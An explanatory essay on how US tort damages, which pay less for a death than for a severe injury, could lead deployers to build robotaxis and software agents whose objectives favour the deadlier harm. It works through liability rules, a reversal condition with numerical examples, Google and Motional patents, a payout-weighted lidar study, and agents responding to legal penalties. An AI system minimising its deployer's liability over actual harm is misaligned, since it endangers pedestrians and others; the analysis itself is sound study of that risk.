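# How liability rules can reward autonomous systems for choosing the worse harm

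## What does a damages award pay for?

Under liability law, courts make people and companies pay for the injuries they cause. The law also applies to deployers, the companies that put autonomous systems such as driverless taxis, delivery robots or software agents into use and answer for what those systems do. A deployer's engineers, unlike a human driver, can specify long before any accident how the machine should trade one kind of harm against another. They could base those trade-offs on the damages courts award, but an injurer pays in full for some losses, in part for others and for some not at all. If the deployer designs the system to keep those payments low, the system may choose the harm that costs the company less and hurts people more. Whether that happens depends on details of the law and of the engineering.

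### Carelessness and defects

A tort is a wrongful act that harms someone and gives the victim a right to sue for money. In the United States, torts are mostly a matter of state law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023). Judges developed the rules case by case, and legislatures have since added statutes. The same crash can therefore cost an injurer different amounts in different states. The victim, not a prosecutor, brings the case and has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not.

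Courts decide most accident cases under the law of negligence, which makes people liable for taking less care than the law requires. The victim must prove that the injurer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises. To prove causation, the victim must show that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness and that the injurer could have foreseen that sort of result. Good intentions are not a defence, because courts compare the injurer's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts the leading case, in which a farmer tried in good faith to stop a hayrick from catching fire but made the danger worse and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court held him liable.

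Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm even if it wasn't careless. The best-known form is product liability, under which the commercial seller of a defective product pays for injuries the defect causes. A robotaxi's victim might argue that the deployer ran its service carelessly or that the driving system was defective. A company that sells rides may answer the second claim by saying that it didn't sell the car.

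### The award for an injury

Suppose a crash leaves a thirty-year-old woman paralysed and she wins her case. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Personal Injury Damages* (2021), a model text for judges to read to jurors, sets out what she can recover. The award covers her reasonable medical and nursing costs and her lost earning capacity. Jurors assess her own capacity, not an average person's, and she has one even if she never held a job. They add her probable future losses, using life tables to decide how many years to count, then reduce the future sums to present value because she gets the money now and can invest it. All of these are economic damages, meaning compensation for money losses.

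Noneconomic damages cover losses without a market price. For her, they include physical pain, mental suffering, the pleasures she can no longer enjoy and the lost use of her body. There is no formula for calculating them. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3905A. Physical Pain, Mental Suffering, and Emotional Distress (Noneconomic Damage)* (2025) requires jurors to decide on a reasonable amount based on the evidence and their common sense.

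### The award for a death

If the same woman dies, most of that list no longer applies, because she will not need the nursing or feel the pain. In California, two separate claims remain.

The first, for wrongful death, belongs to her survivors and measures what they lost. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3921. Wrongful Death (Death of an Adult)* (2025) has jurors count the financial support she would have given her family, the gifts and household services, and the funeral expenses. They may add a sum for lost love, companionship and guidance, but not for the survivors' grief or her own pain. Financial support counts only for the years both she and the survivor would have lived, so elderly parents recover little of what a young daughter might have given over a lifetime.

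The second claim, called a survival action, belongs to the dead woman's estate. It covers what she lost between the injury and her death, such as hospital bills and a few weeks' wages. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3919. Survival Damages (Code Civ. Proc., § 377.34)* (2025), jurors "may not award damages for any loss" from her shortened life span. For a few years the estate could also claim for the pain she felt before dying. That rule expired on December 31, 2025, and estates that file now can recover only economic losses and, in limited circumstances, punitive damages (DLA Piper, 2026).

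So neither claim pays for what the life was worth to the person who lost it. California differs from some other states in the details (Colorado, for example, lets survivors recover for grief), but wrongful death law generally compensates the family's loss rather than the victim's.

One crash led to both kinds of award. In 2019 a Tesla running on Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that still needs a human driver, went through a T-shaped intersection and struck a young couple. CBS News' *Tesla ordered to pay $200 million in punitive damages over fatal crash* reports that Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was killed and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. In August 2025 a Miami jury valued her parents' suffering at $59 million and his losses at $70 million, according to Hanson Bridgett (2025). A California jury could not have awarded the parents anything for grief. The jurors assigned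 67% of the blame to the driver and 33% to Tesla, according to the Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), and Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million. A single verdict this large is weak evidence of what deaths and injuries usually cost.

### Punishment, limits and settlements

The same jury ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge has refused to set the verdict aside, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Florida district court judge denies Tesla's posttrial motions* (2026). Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish and deter. They require egregious conduct and are very rare outside the United States. In California, a victim's family cannot normally get them through a wrongful death claim, though the estate can sometimes get them.

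Legislatures also limit or fix some awards. A damages cap is a legal upper limit on an award, and it may apply per victim, per kind of loss or per event. A damages schedule is a fixed table of payments for listed injuries or deaths. A jury instruction from the Colorado Judicial Branch describes a state statute that contains both a cap and something close to a schedule with a single entry. Survivors can claim noneconomic losses up to a limit, or choose a set sum called a solatium, which they receive once the defendant admits liability or the court finds it.

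The two sides settle the vast majority of tort cases, usually on private terms, and few claims reach a jury. Beider and Elliott (2003), in *The Economics of U.S. Tort Liability*, a primer for the Congressional Budget Office, report that 97% of the tort cases concluded in federal district courts in fiscal year 2000 ended before a verdict. A deployer estimating what an injury will cost therefore has to forecast settlements. But both sides consider what a jury might do when they bargain, so the rules about awards also affect settlements.

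### The sum that deters and the sum that compensates

Economists usually justify making injurers pay as a way to deter harm. Beider and Elliott explain that an injurer that expects to pay one more dollar for each extra dollar of harm has reason to take every precaution that is worth its cost, and no others.

A sensor that costs $50 a year per car and removes a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $100,000 injury is worth buying, because the risk costs society $100 a year. A company that expects to pay the full $100,000 for an injury will buy the sensor. A company that expects to pay only $40,000 has expected payments of $40 a year, so it has no financial reason to buy it. Injurers often pay less than the full harm because some injuries are never traced to their cause, some victims never sue, and an insurer may pay the damages without raising the premium to match. *Tort Damages* (Arlen, 1998),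 a survey of the economic literature, cites evidence that fewer than 6% of victims of medical negligence obtain compensation. Large punitive awards can have the opposite effect, making an injurer expect to pay more than the harm.

Negligence complicates this because a careful injurer owes nothing, while one that falls below the required care owes the whole award. That increase in liability can be large enough to keep injurers careful even when awards are less than the harm, a result Arlen credits to the economist Robert Cooter. But Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, whom Arlen also discusses, point out that a court has to know how large a harm is before it can decide how much care was due. If courts undervalue the harm, they are likely to require too little care as well. Negligence also gives a careful company no reason to drive fewer miles, although every mile carries some risk.

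Evidence for the theory is limited. Beider and Elliott found that there was generally no data showing how liability changes the care people take. The best study they had of punitive damages compared the 46 states that allowed them with the four that did not, and found no sign of fewer environmental or safety torts in the 46. With only four states in the comparison group, the result is weak evidence either way.

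Some philosophers of law, including Ernest Weinrib, reject the view that tort law exists to deter harm. On their corrective-justice view, a tort case is about a wrong that one particular person did to another, and the payment repairs that wrong. Any incentives it creates are a side effect. This is a serious objection to deterrence as an account of what tort law is, but a deployer owes the same damages on either theory and can plan around them.

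Another common answer is that damages compensate victims, but the tort system is an expensive way to do this. According to Beider and Elliott's figures, victims who filed claims received 46 cents of each dollar spent directly on the system, and the rest went to lawyers' fees and insurance expenses. A more serious problem is that compensation and deterrence can require different amounts. For a wrecked car the amounts are the same, because the car's market price both replaces the owner's loss and shows the injurer how large it was. For a death they differ. A man with no family has no use for money after he dies, so he would not buy life insurance, and parents seldom insure the lives of small children. If damages are judged as insurance, the right payment for such deaths is close to nothing. But while he is alive, the same man would want drivers to take considerable care not to kill him, so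 deterrence requires a larger payment.

Economists measure that second quantity with the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount people will pay for small cuts in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, uses the VSL for deterrence and treats court awards mainly as insurance for the family. He writes that the VSL is roughly ten times a worker's lost earnings, which are generally a principal part of the compensation for a death. By his argument, a company that values lives by court awards will spend too little on preventing deaths.

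### How a penalty steers a machine

It is hard to know how much such prices change the behaviour of human injurers. They can directly affect how an autonomous system behaves, because its builders design or train it to improve a numerical score, called its objective, that includes penalties for bad outcomes.

In a simple driving system, the software proposes many paths for the next few seconds, predicts what would happen on each, and scores them. A path gains points for progress and a smooth ride, and loses points for hard braking, crossing a line and, above all, any chance of hitting someone. The car follows the path with the best score. In the simplest version, the deduction for a possible harm is its predicted probability multiplied by a harm weight, the penalty engineers set for that kind of harm. That weight is the only thing in the score that represents how bad a death is. If engineers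 raise the weight on hitting a cyclist, paths that pass close to cyclists score lower and the car leaves more room, even without a rule requiring it.

Other systems use an objective only in training, when a procedure repeatedly adjusts the software towards behaviour that scores higher. The finished system may contain no identifiable weight for death relative to injury, but an observer can still infer one from how much extra risk of injury the system accepts to avoid a given risk of death.

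Suppose the woman of thirty steps out from between two parked vans, too close for a robotaxi to stop. If the car brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane, it will very probably hit her at a speed she would survive, but the impact could well leave her paralysed. If it brakes and swerves, it will probably miss her. But steering leaves the tyres less grip for braking, so if the swerve fails, the car hits her faster and is much more likely to kill her. Overall, swerving carries a higher risk of killing her than staying in lane does, but a lower risk of maiming her.

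Which option is better depends on how likely each outcome is and on how much worse it is to die than to live with the injury. People can disagree in good faith about how much worse death is. But if the harm weights come from the deployer's expected payments, the choice depends instead on how much her family could recover for her death compared with how much she could recover for a lifetime of care.

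## When does a mispriced harm change what a system does?

Liability rules can push a robotaxi towards the worse manoeuvre when the company pays a small part of the cost of the worse harm and nearly all the cost of the lesser one. Low payments alone don't have this effect, because a company that pays far too little for every harm its cars do can still have reason to choose the lesser one.

The $50 sensor example used economists' usual model, in which an injurer weighs the cost of care against what it expects to pay for accidents. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) shows that the same reasoning works when care affects both the likelihood and the severity of an accident. A choice between swerving and braking needs this wider version because each manoeuvre risks a different accident.

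### What the deployer adds up

Suppose a deployer designs its self-driving car to take whichever action costs the deployer least. For each possible action, the engineers start with the operating cost, such as lost time, electricity and brake wear. For every harm the action might cause, they then add the probability of the harm multiplied by what the deployer expects to pay if it happens.

That expected payment is the usual award or settlement multiplied by the chance that someone sues and collects. If the usual award for a death is $2.5 million and four families in five would collect it, the company expects to pay $2 million per death. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for the purpose of deterrence, courts should ordinarily add punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. If half of all injurers escape liability, doubling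 the award restores the right incentive.

The payment ratio is the expected payment divided by the harm's full cost to society. The company that had no financial reason to buy the sensor had a payment ratio of 0.4, because it expected to pay only $40,000 for a $100,000 injury.

Now suppose the ratio is 0.4 for every harm. The company's expected payments for any action are then 40% of the action's expected harm, so ranking actions by expected payments gives the same order as ranking them by expected harm. If two actions cost the same to carry out, the less harmful one is still cheaper for the company.

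If liability is the same low fraction of every harm, the company still makes the wrong choice when safety costs money, as it did with the sensor. Its system takes too many risks but still ranks them correctly.

### The condition for a reversal

Unequal ratios can change how a system ranks its actions. Suppose two actions have the same operating cost, but one risks only a death, with probability q_D, and the other risks only a severe injury, with probability q_I. The social costs of the two harms are H_D and H_I, and the deployer's expected payments for them are L_D and L_I.

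The action that risks a death is worse for society if q_D × H_D is greater than q_I × H_I, or equivalently, if q_D/q_I is greater than H_I/H_D.

The same action is cheaper for the deployer if q_D × L_D < q_I × L_I, or equivalently, if q_D/q_I < L_I/L_D.

So the deployer wrongly prefers the deadlier action when both are true:

H_I/H_D < q_D/q_I < L_I/L_D

The death has to be likely enough, compared with the injury, to make the action that risks it worse for people. But it can't be so likely that this action becomes the more expensive one despite the low price of a death.

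There is room between the two limits only if the injury has a higher payment ratio than the death. If the injury's ratio is twice the death's, the upper limit is twice the lower one. If the ratios are equal, the limits coincide and no reversal can happen. If the death has the higher ratio, the company makes the opposite error and accepts too many injuries to avoid a death.

This derivation applies standard deterrence theory rather than empirical evidence, so it can't show whether any real deployer designs its system to minimise this bill.

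### Two manoeuvres with numbers

In a simpler emergency than the one with the parked vans, swerving carries a 2% chance of killing a pedestrian, and braking in lane carries a 1% chance of a critical injury. Neither option carries any other risk. The death would cost society $14.2 million and the injury $8.4 million, figures based on the values that the US Department of Transportation uses to judge safety spending. The deployer expects to pay $2 million for the death and $8 million for the injury, both invented figures.

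| | Swerve | Brake in lane |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2% chance of a death | 1% chance of a critical injury |
| Expected cost to society | $284,000 | $84,000 |
| Deployer's expected payment | $40,000 | $80,000 |

The cheapest car for the deployer is one that swerves. Swerving saves the company $40,000 in expectation and costs society an extra $200,000. The operating costs of the two manoeuvres are tiny compared with those sums.

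The deployer expects to pay about 14% of the cost of the death and 95% of the cost of the injury. The injury's cost is 0.59 times the death's (H_I/H_D), but the deployer's expected payment for the injury is 4 times its expected payment for the death (L_I/L_D). The deployer therefore makes the wrong choice whenever the risk of death is between 0.59 and 4 times the risk of injury. In this case, the risk of death is twice the risk of injury.

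The case for braking depends very little on the $14.2 million and $8.4 million figures, so people who dislike putting a price on life can still accept it. The swerve is twice as likely to kill as the braking is to maim, so braking is the better choice for anyone who thinks the injury is less than twice as bad as death. That includes someone who thinks the two are equally bad.

In the emergency with the vans, either manoeuvre could kill or paralyse the woman. The condition still applies if q_D is the extra risk of death from swerving and q_I is the risk of paralysis that swerving removes. Suppose swerving raises her risk of death by five percentage points and lowers her risk of paralysis by five, and paralysis costs as much as the critical injury. In expectation, swerving then costs society $290,000 and saves the company $300,000.

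The condition depends only on the ratio of the probabilities, so it applies to the tiny risks of ordinary driving as well as to rare emergencies like these. Suppose a car can pass a parked lorry in two ways. One carries a two-in-ten-million chance of a death and the other a one-in-ten-million chance of a critical injury. Each time the car takes the deadlier path, the deployer saves 40 cents and society loses $2. If a fleet does this a million times, the deployer saves $400,000 and society loses $2 million.

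With stakes this small, though, operating costs matter again. If the deadlier path also wasted 50 cents' worth of time, the company would choose the other one. Many mispriced risks probably don't change what the system does, because a second or two of delay costs the company more than the difference in expected payments.

### When payment depends on fault

Casey (2017) reaches a similar conclusion in *Amoral Machines* with a hypothetical. Five teenagers chase a ball into the road in front of an autonomous car, which can either hit them or swerve and overturn, hurting its only passenger. If the company must pay for everyone the car hurts, one payout is cheaper than five, so a profit-maximising company's car swerves. If the law instead bars claims by people whose own carelessness contributed to the accident, the company owes the teenagers nothing and the car hits them. The people and their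 likely injuries are the same in both versions, but the legal bar cuts the payment ratio for the teenagers to zero and leaves the passenger's unchanged.

Casey's second rule is extreme. According to Porat's *Misalignments in Tort Law* (2011), courts in most US states instead reduce the award in proportion to the victim's share of the fault. If the reduction were purely proportional and all six injuries were alike, hitting the teenagers would be cheaper only if they bore more than 80% of the blame.

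In the two-manoeuvre example, the company pays whenever it causes harm, but under negligence it pays only if it was careless, which can restore the right ranking. If a court would call the swerve careless and the braking reasonable, the company expects to pay $40,000 for swerving and nothing for braking, so its car brakes. The ranking reverses only if the company expects to owe money whichever manoeuvre the car picks, as it might under strict liability.

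Low awards can also undermine negligence rules. Porat gives the example of an injurer who creates an expected harm of 10 and could remove it for 7, so a court would find the injurer careless for not doing so. If the law makes the injurer pay for only half of the harm, the expected liability is 5, and being careless is cheaper than taking the precaution.

### Marginal deterrence and multitasking

In a well-known version of the problem from criminal law, Stigler (1970) pointed out in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that heavy penalties for small crimes can leave people with no reason to avoid large ones. If the state executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker faces no greater penalty for killing his victim. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Penalties need to rise with harm to maintain what Stigler called marginal deterrence.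 The invented payments in the robotaxi example create a worse incentive than Stigler's cases, because the penalty falls as the harm rises.

Later work complicates the idea that every harm should have a payment ratio of one. Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, considers people who will do some harm anyway, such as a polluter deciding which of two pollutants to discharge. Penalties may then need to rise more steeply with harm than if each person had only one harmful act to consider. That result assumes every kind of offender is equally likely to be caught. If the authorities can target particular acts, the best penalties are equal. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, find that among less harmful acts, an extra dollar of harm should add less than a dollar to the expected penalty. So when enforcement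 costs money, the ideal ratios may differ somewhat between harms. Neither paper recommends a lower expected penalty for the worse act.

The economics of employment offers a closer parallel to an engineered objective. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an agent, such as an employee, whose tasks compete for the same attention. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and instead drill what the test covers. Factory workers on piece rates may produce more goods of lower quality, or wear out the machines. A strong reward for the task that is easy to measure draws effort away from the others, and sometimes a fixed wage with no incentives works better. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) treats the design of AI rewards as an instance of the same problem, in which the designer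 has to rely on imperfect proxies.

Avoiding deaths and avoiding injuries are two such tasks for a robotaxi. In the example, the law sets a nearly accurate price on the injury and a very low one on the death, and the accurate price is part of the reason the car doesn't brake. If the company expected to pay only 14% of the cost of the injury too, about $1.2 million, its car would brake. That would be a poor remedy, since the company would then spend less on preventing either harm. But raising one award towards the full harm while leaving another low can make a system's choices worse.

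The parallel with Holmstrom and Milgrom is limited. Their problem arises because some tasks are hard to measure, whereas a court can easily tell that someone has died. Preventing deaths and preventing injuries also often don't compete. Driving more slowly near parked vans makes both less likely, so a company that slows its cars to avoid paying for injuries will also save lives. The reversal matters only when reducing one risk raises the other.

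### Costs other than damages

What a death costs the company includes any loss of customers or of its permit, as well as damages. In the two-manoeuvre example, if injuries bring no such losses, an extra cost of just over $2 million per death would make the car brake. Removing the reversal for every possible pair of risks would take an extra cost of about $11.5 million per death. A robotaxi company that depends on public goodwill could plausibly lose the smaller sum after one badly handled death, but the larger loss is harder to count on.

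Reputation also protects some people better than others. Shavell observes that customers pay less for a product they know to be dangerous, so a company has reason to protect them even without liability. Pedestrians are usually not the company's customers, so this incentive does not cover them. In October 2016, as Casey recounts, a Mercedes-Benz executive implied that the company's future autonomous cars would save the people inside even if that meant harming pedestrians. Within days of the outcry, Mercedes said that he had been misquoted and that it wanted the highest possible safety for all road users. Public anger clearly changed what the company said, but the episode doesn't show whether it changed any software.

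If bad publicity makes a company lose more business over a death than over an injury, the company has a selfish reason to prefer the injury, and the pedestrian is better off whatever the motive. Casey thinks such complications make a profit-maximising robot's behaviour more nuanced but no more ethical, which seems to overlook this benefit.

Regulators can add to the incentives that liability creates or override them. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, expects society to regulate the dangers of these vehicles as well as impose liability for them. If a regulator can suspend a service after a death, the threat of suspension may far outweigh any settlement. Criminal law might have the same effect, though probably less often. Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, suggested that punitive damages and criminal liability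 could close the gap between the care the law requires towards people's lives and the damages it awards for their deaths. Porat replied that courts don't routinely impose either in the kinds of case he had studied.

Uncertainty about awards can also shrink the difference a company sees between the two harms. The calculation assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a 10% chance of losing $10,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,000, and so considers only the average award. A company that fears a ruinous verdict will assign an extra cost to whichever harm has the less predictable awards, and that could be the death. The Miami jury in the Tesla case put similar sums on the death and the severe injury, so a cautious company might plan as if the two harms cost it nearly the same. A company that has no idea what either harm will cost also has little reason to make its software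 treat them differently.

Uncertainty doesn't cancel a consistent gap between damages and the true harm. Shavell argues that courts could use rough averages without much effect on how people drive, because drivers know so little in advance about whom they might hurt and how badly. An autonomous system may have more information, since it can estimate how fast it would hit someone on each path. Averages would still cause few problems if courts used one for deaths and another for critical injuries, and each was close to the true harm. Errors in individual awards tend to even out over many cases, but a rule that leaves out most of the harm of a death lowers the average itself.

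Finally, engineers may refuse to build such a system. A team that thinks death is worse than injury can set its harm weights accordingly, whatever the awards are. Casey expects companies to put profit ahead of such scruples, and cites the fact that Tesla ties Autopilot's speed closely to the legal limit. But following a clear legal rule is very different from weighting deaths and injuries by what they cost in court. In the example of the parked lorry, a company that ignored the awards and protected life would also give up only 40 cents each time, which some companies would surely pay.

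## How does liability get into a system's objective?

There is no public proof that any company has used damages data to set a deployed system's harm weights. But companies seldom publish their weights, so the lack of proof is only weak evidence that none do this. For now, the concern is based mostly on a prediction about how companies behave and on patents and experiments that show how payments could enter a design.

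### Casey's prediction

The prediction comes from Casey, whose example of the five teenagers showed how a change in the law could change what a car does. He borrows an idea from Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who in 1897 recommended looking at the law as a "bad man" would. A bad man cares nothing for ethical rules, but he wants to avoid paying damages or going to jail. Casey thinks profit-seeking companies will take the same point of view and design their robots to reduce the harms that courts make them pay for, rather than harm overall.

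A simple driving system scores a path by multiplying the probability of each harm by its weight, and Casey locates the problem in this calculation. In 1947, the federal judge Learned Hand used a similar calculation to define negligence as failing to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. Hand's formula counts everyone's losses, but Casey expects a company's version to count only what the company will have to pay, so the weight of each harm would depend largely on the legal sanctions it would bring.

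Casey admits that this is a simplification. In a footnote he lists complications, including insurance, technical limits, the cost of information and the gap between employees' interests and the company's. He agrees with the legal scholar Margo Schlanger that such complications have only marginal effects. That is probably right for some of them, but not all.

A deployer that wants to base its weights on liability has to forecast what it will pay for each kind of harm, which is hard because most settlements are private. But a rough forecast may be good enough. In the example of the swerve and the critical injury, a car designed to minimize the company's costs swerves as long as the company expects to pay less than $4 million for a death. The company expected to pay $2 million, so the true figure could be almost twice its forecast and the car would still do the wrong thing.

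The technical limits also look temporary. Software that predicts only "collision with a pedestrian" can't favour deaths over injuries, whatever the law is. But a car can estimate impact speed, which is a decent guide to severity. Casey expects the incentive to build liability-minimising systems to grow as they become easier to build.

The gap between employees and the company seems more serious. The engineers who set the weights don't pay the damages, and they work separately from the lawyers who know what claims cost. Someone would have to pass the damages data from the lawyers to the engineers, which would probably leave a written record. If a victim's lawyer obtained a table of harm weights copied from average settlements, it would be a strong argument for punitive damages. Ford and GM both suffered for internal papers that put a price on deaths. A company that reasoned consistently like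 Holmes's bad man would therefore see that copying settlement averages into the weights, the most literal way to minimise liability, is itself a legal risk. It might avoid writing such a table and let liability shape the system in less visible ways.

Some engineers also deny that they weigh people against each other. Casey quotes Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, as saying it isn't possible to judge the worth of one person against another, "convict versus nun". But a company that refuses to compare individuals may still need a number for how much worse it is to hit a pedestrian than a truck.

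### The weights in Google's patent

Google published numbers of this kind in US patent 9,176,500, *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2015). The patent describes a car stopped behind a large truck and unable to see the traffic light properly. The car could pull into the left-hand lane for a better view, but that brings new risks. It multiplies the weight of each bad event by the event's probability to get a penalty.

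| Bad event | Weight | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The large truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| Spoiling a planned right turn | 50 | 100% if the car plans to turn, otherwise 0% | 50 or 0 |
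| Losing information from the camera | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Losing information from another sensor | 2 | 25% | 0.5 |

If the car doesn't plan to turn right, the penalties add up to 8. Knowing the colour of the light is worth 100 points, and changing lanes raises the chance of reading it correctly from 60% to 90%, a gain of 30 points. The move therefore scores 30 minus 8, or 22. The example sets the threshold at 10, so the car changes lanes. If the car does plan to turn right, the penalties add up to 58, so it stays behind the truck.

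A spoiled right turn has a weight of 50 and hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 100,000, so a car with these weights would accept a risk of up to one in 2,000 of hitting somebody to save its turn. If hitting a pedestrian cost society $1 million on average, the turn would have to be worth $500 to justify that risk, which is absurd for a taxi ride.

That is a good reason not to read the table as Google's considered view of what a pedestrian is worth. Teller and Lombrozo call the example's details illustrative. They describe the weights as measures of each event's severity and don't attribute them to liability. A patent also doesn't show what software any car runs. The table has a single entry for hitting a pedestrian, so on its own it couldn't make a car prefer a death to an injury. The engineers would need separate entries for death and injury, or a weight that changed with impact speed.

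The example does show how directly a weight can affect ordinary driving. With no turn planned and the other numbers fixed, the car pulls out to get a better look at a traffic light as long as the chance of hitting a pedestrian is below 0.013%. If engineers cut the pedestrian weight from 100,000 to 20,000, perhaps because that was closer to what the company expected to pay, the limit would rise fivefold, to 0.065%.

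### A sensor that follows the settlements

In at least one published design, payouts supplied some of the weights. A standard lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, spreads its power evenly in all directions. In *Misdetection Risk-aware Adaptive LiDAR Sensing for Automotive Driving*, Hogendoorn, Wosten and colleagues (2025) set out to send more power towards places where failing to spot something would be costly. They justify giving priority to crosswalks by saying that the "financial consequences" of missing a pedestrian far exceed those of overlooking a distant vehicle.

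Hogendoorn and colleagues' software divides the area around the car into half-metre squares and scores the risk of missing something in each one. A square that pedestrians can enter has a weight of 1, and one that only vehicles can enter has a weight of 0.552. For these weights they cite two web pages from a law firm, Brown & Crouppen, one on the average car accident settlement and the other on the average payout for a pedestrian hit by a car. The weight affects both a square's basic score and an extra score that rises the longer the lidar goes without scanning the square.

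For objects that the lidar has already spotted, the team instead took the weights from studies of crash severity. A pedestrian again has a weight of 1, but a car has 0.909, before an adjustment for the angle of impact. So a vehicle's weight relative to a pedestrian's is much lower when it comes from payouts than when it comes from severity. The two kinds of weight are used for slightly different purposes, so the gap isn't a clean measure of how far payouts depart from harm, but it does show that the choice of source can matter a lot.

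The team tested the design in simulation on seven 20-second scenes from a public collection of driving recordings. It reduced the total risk score by about 40% compared with spreading power evenly. But the weights define that score, so a 40% cut doesn't mean 40% fewer people would get hurt. In this case, the payouts pushed the sensor towards watching for pedestrians, which most people would want anyway.

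The university researchers who did this study had no claims to pay. They needed to compare two different kinds of accident, and average payouts gave them a ready-made common unit. Casey's argument depends on the profit motive, but damages data could also get into an objective because they are convenient.

### Routes that leave the weights alone

A company can let liability shape its system without changing any harm weights. Suppose it has two versions of its driving software and releases the one with lower expected claims. Over 100 million miles, the new version would cause two more deaths than the old one and one fewer critical injury. With the invented payments from the earlier example ($2 million for a death and $8 million for the injury), the new version saves the company $4 million. At the government-based values of $14.2 million and $8.4 million, it costs society $20 million. The company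 therefore releases the new version, even though its engineers may have chosen every weight in good faith.

Liability can also enter through the training data. A company that runs a large fleet records far more near misses than its engineers can study. If they rank the recordings by the claim each one might have led to, the system will train mostly on situations that are expensive for the company, and less on dangerous situations that rarely lead to a claim. Neither this nor the release rule requires bad intentions. Businesses naturally measure expected claims, and someone who uses them may think of them simply as a measure of safety. Other designs include the law openly, using planners whose rules define when the car would be to blame.

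Insurers could have a similar influence. An insurer pays claims, so it has much less reason to care about harm that nobody claims for. It might offer a deployer a lower premium for keeping its cars off certain roads or lowering their top speed. Many such conditions would make everyone safer. But if an insurer could see that one version of the software led to cheaper claims but more deaths, it would reward that version with lower premiums. An insurer that knew nothing about the software and charged every deployer the same rate per mile would weaken the link between liability and design.

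Insurance data could also affect where the cars go. In *Risk processing for vehicles having autonomous driving capabilities*, a patent owned by the driverless-car company Motional, Chang, Weinstein and colleagues (2021) describe a database of risks along a route. The database may include the value of insurance claims from risky situations, the cost of repairs and the price of policies that cover such risks. The system learns where and when trouble is common, and the car can then slow down in a risky area or plan a path around it. Chang and colleagues also suggest using the car's own risk factors, such as its mileage, worn parts and the areas it passes through, to calculate insurance premiums.

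Slowing down where crashes are frequent is sensible, and the patent doesn't prove that Motional uses claim values. It includes them in a long list with items such as the weather and the settings of street lights. Ranking routes by the size of past claims instead of by the number and severity of injuries would be dangerous, because cars would then favour streets where victims tend to receive less compensation.

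### Inferring the weights of a learned driver

Many newer driving systems have no table like Google's. Instead, a neural network learns from examples to turn sensor data into a path for the car. Any trade-offs it makes are spread across millions of internal numbers, so how it weighs one outcome against another has to be inferred from what the car does.

In principle, a tester can do this by finding the point at which the car changes its mind. Imagine a series of simulated scenes in which the car can either pass close to a cyclist, with a small risk of killing her, or brake sharply, with a small risk that the driver behind suffers a critical injury. The tester holds the risk of death at one in a million and slowly raises the risk of injury. At first the car brakes. Suppose it switches to the close pass once the risk of injury exceeds three in a million. At the switching point the two penalties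 are equal:

w_D × q_D = w_I × q_I

Here w_D and w_I are the harm weights for the death and the injury, and q_D and q_I are their probabilities. The ratio w_D/w_I is therefore q_I/q_D, which is 3 in this case, so the car behaves as if a death were three times as bad as a critical injury.

The tester can compare that ratio with the two that matter for a reversal. In the swerving example, a death has about 1.7 times the social cost of a critical injury, but the deployer's expected payment for it is only a quarter as large. A car with a ratio of 3 is more protective of life than the social costs require, and one with a ratio near 0.25 would be weighting the two harms roughly in line with the deployer's expected payments.

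The method has several problems. Braking also makes the trip slower and less comfortable, so the tester has to vary those effects too and separate their influence. A harder problem is that the car acts on its own estimates of the risks, which may differ from the tester's. If it underestimates how often close passes kill cyclists, it will pass too close even if its weight for death is high. From the car's behaviour alone, the tester may not be able to tell an underestimated risk from a low weight. Computer scientists who work on inverse reinforcement learning, the task of recovering objectives from behaviour, have long known that many objectives can fit the same behaviour. A driving system trained by machine learning may also use one ratio on wet roads and another on dry ones.

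Even a reliable ratio of 0.25 wouldn't prove that the weights came from damages. Fatal crashes are very rare in driving records, so a system might learn too little about avoiding them whatever the law says. A ratio that moved after a legislature changed the damages for a death, while the company's crash data and safety policy stayed the same, would be better evidence. Internal documents would be better still, and a lawsuit might force the company to disclose them.

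### Telling a software agent about the fine

Liability can be built into the objective of a language-model agent more easily, because a deployer can describe the legal consequences in the agent's written instructions. Whether agents would respond sensibly is disputed. Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives and enforcement might not work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

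Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, are more optimistic. They point out that agents already try another approach when one fails or takes too long. They argue that legal penalties should therefore work even on an agent with no respect for the law, provided that the penalties get in the way of its goals and it learns about them. To persuade doubters, they built an interactive simulation in which readers can watch real language models adapt to changing legal incentives. This demonstration is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment with measured rates.

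They want the law to use this responsiveness to make agents behave better. But if they are right, an agent that responds well to accurate penalties will also respond to penalties that are too low or fall mainly on the lesser harm.

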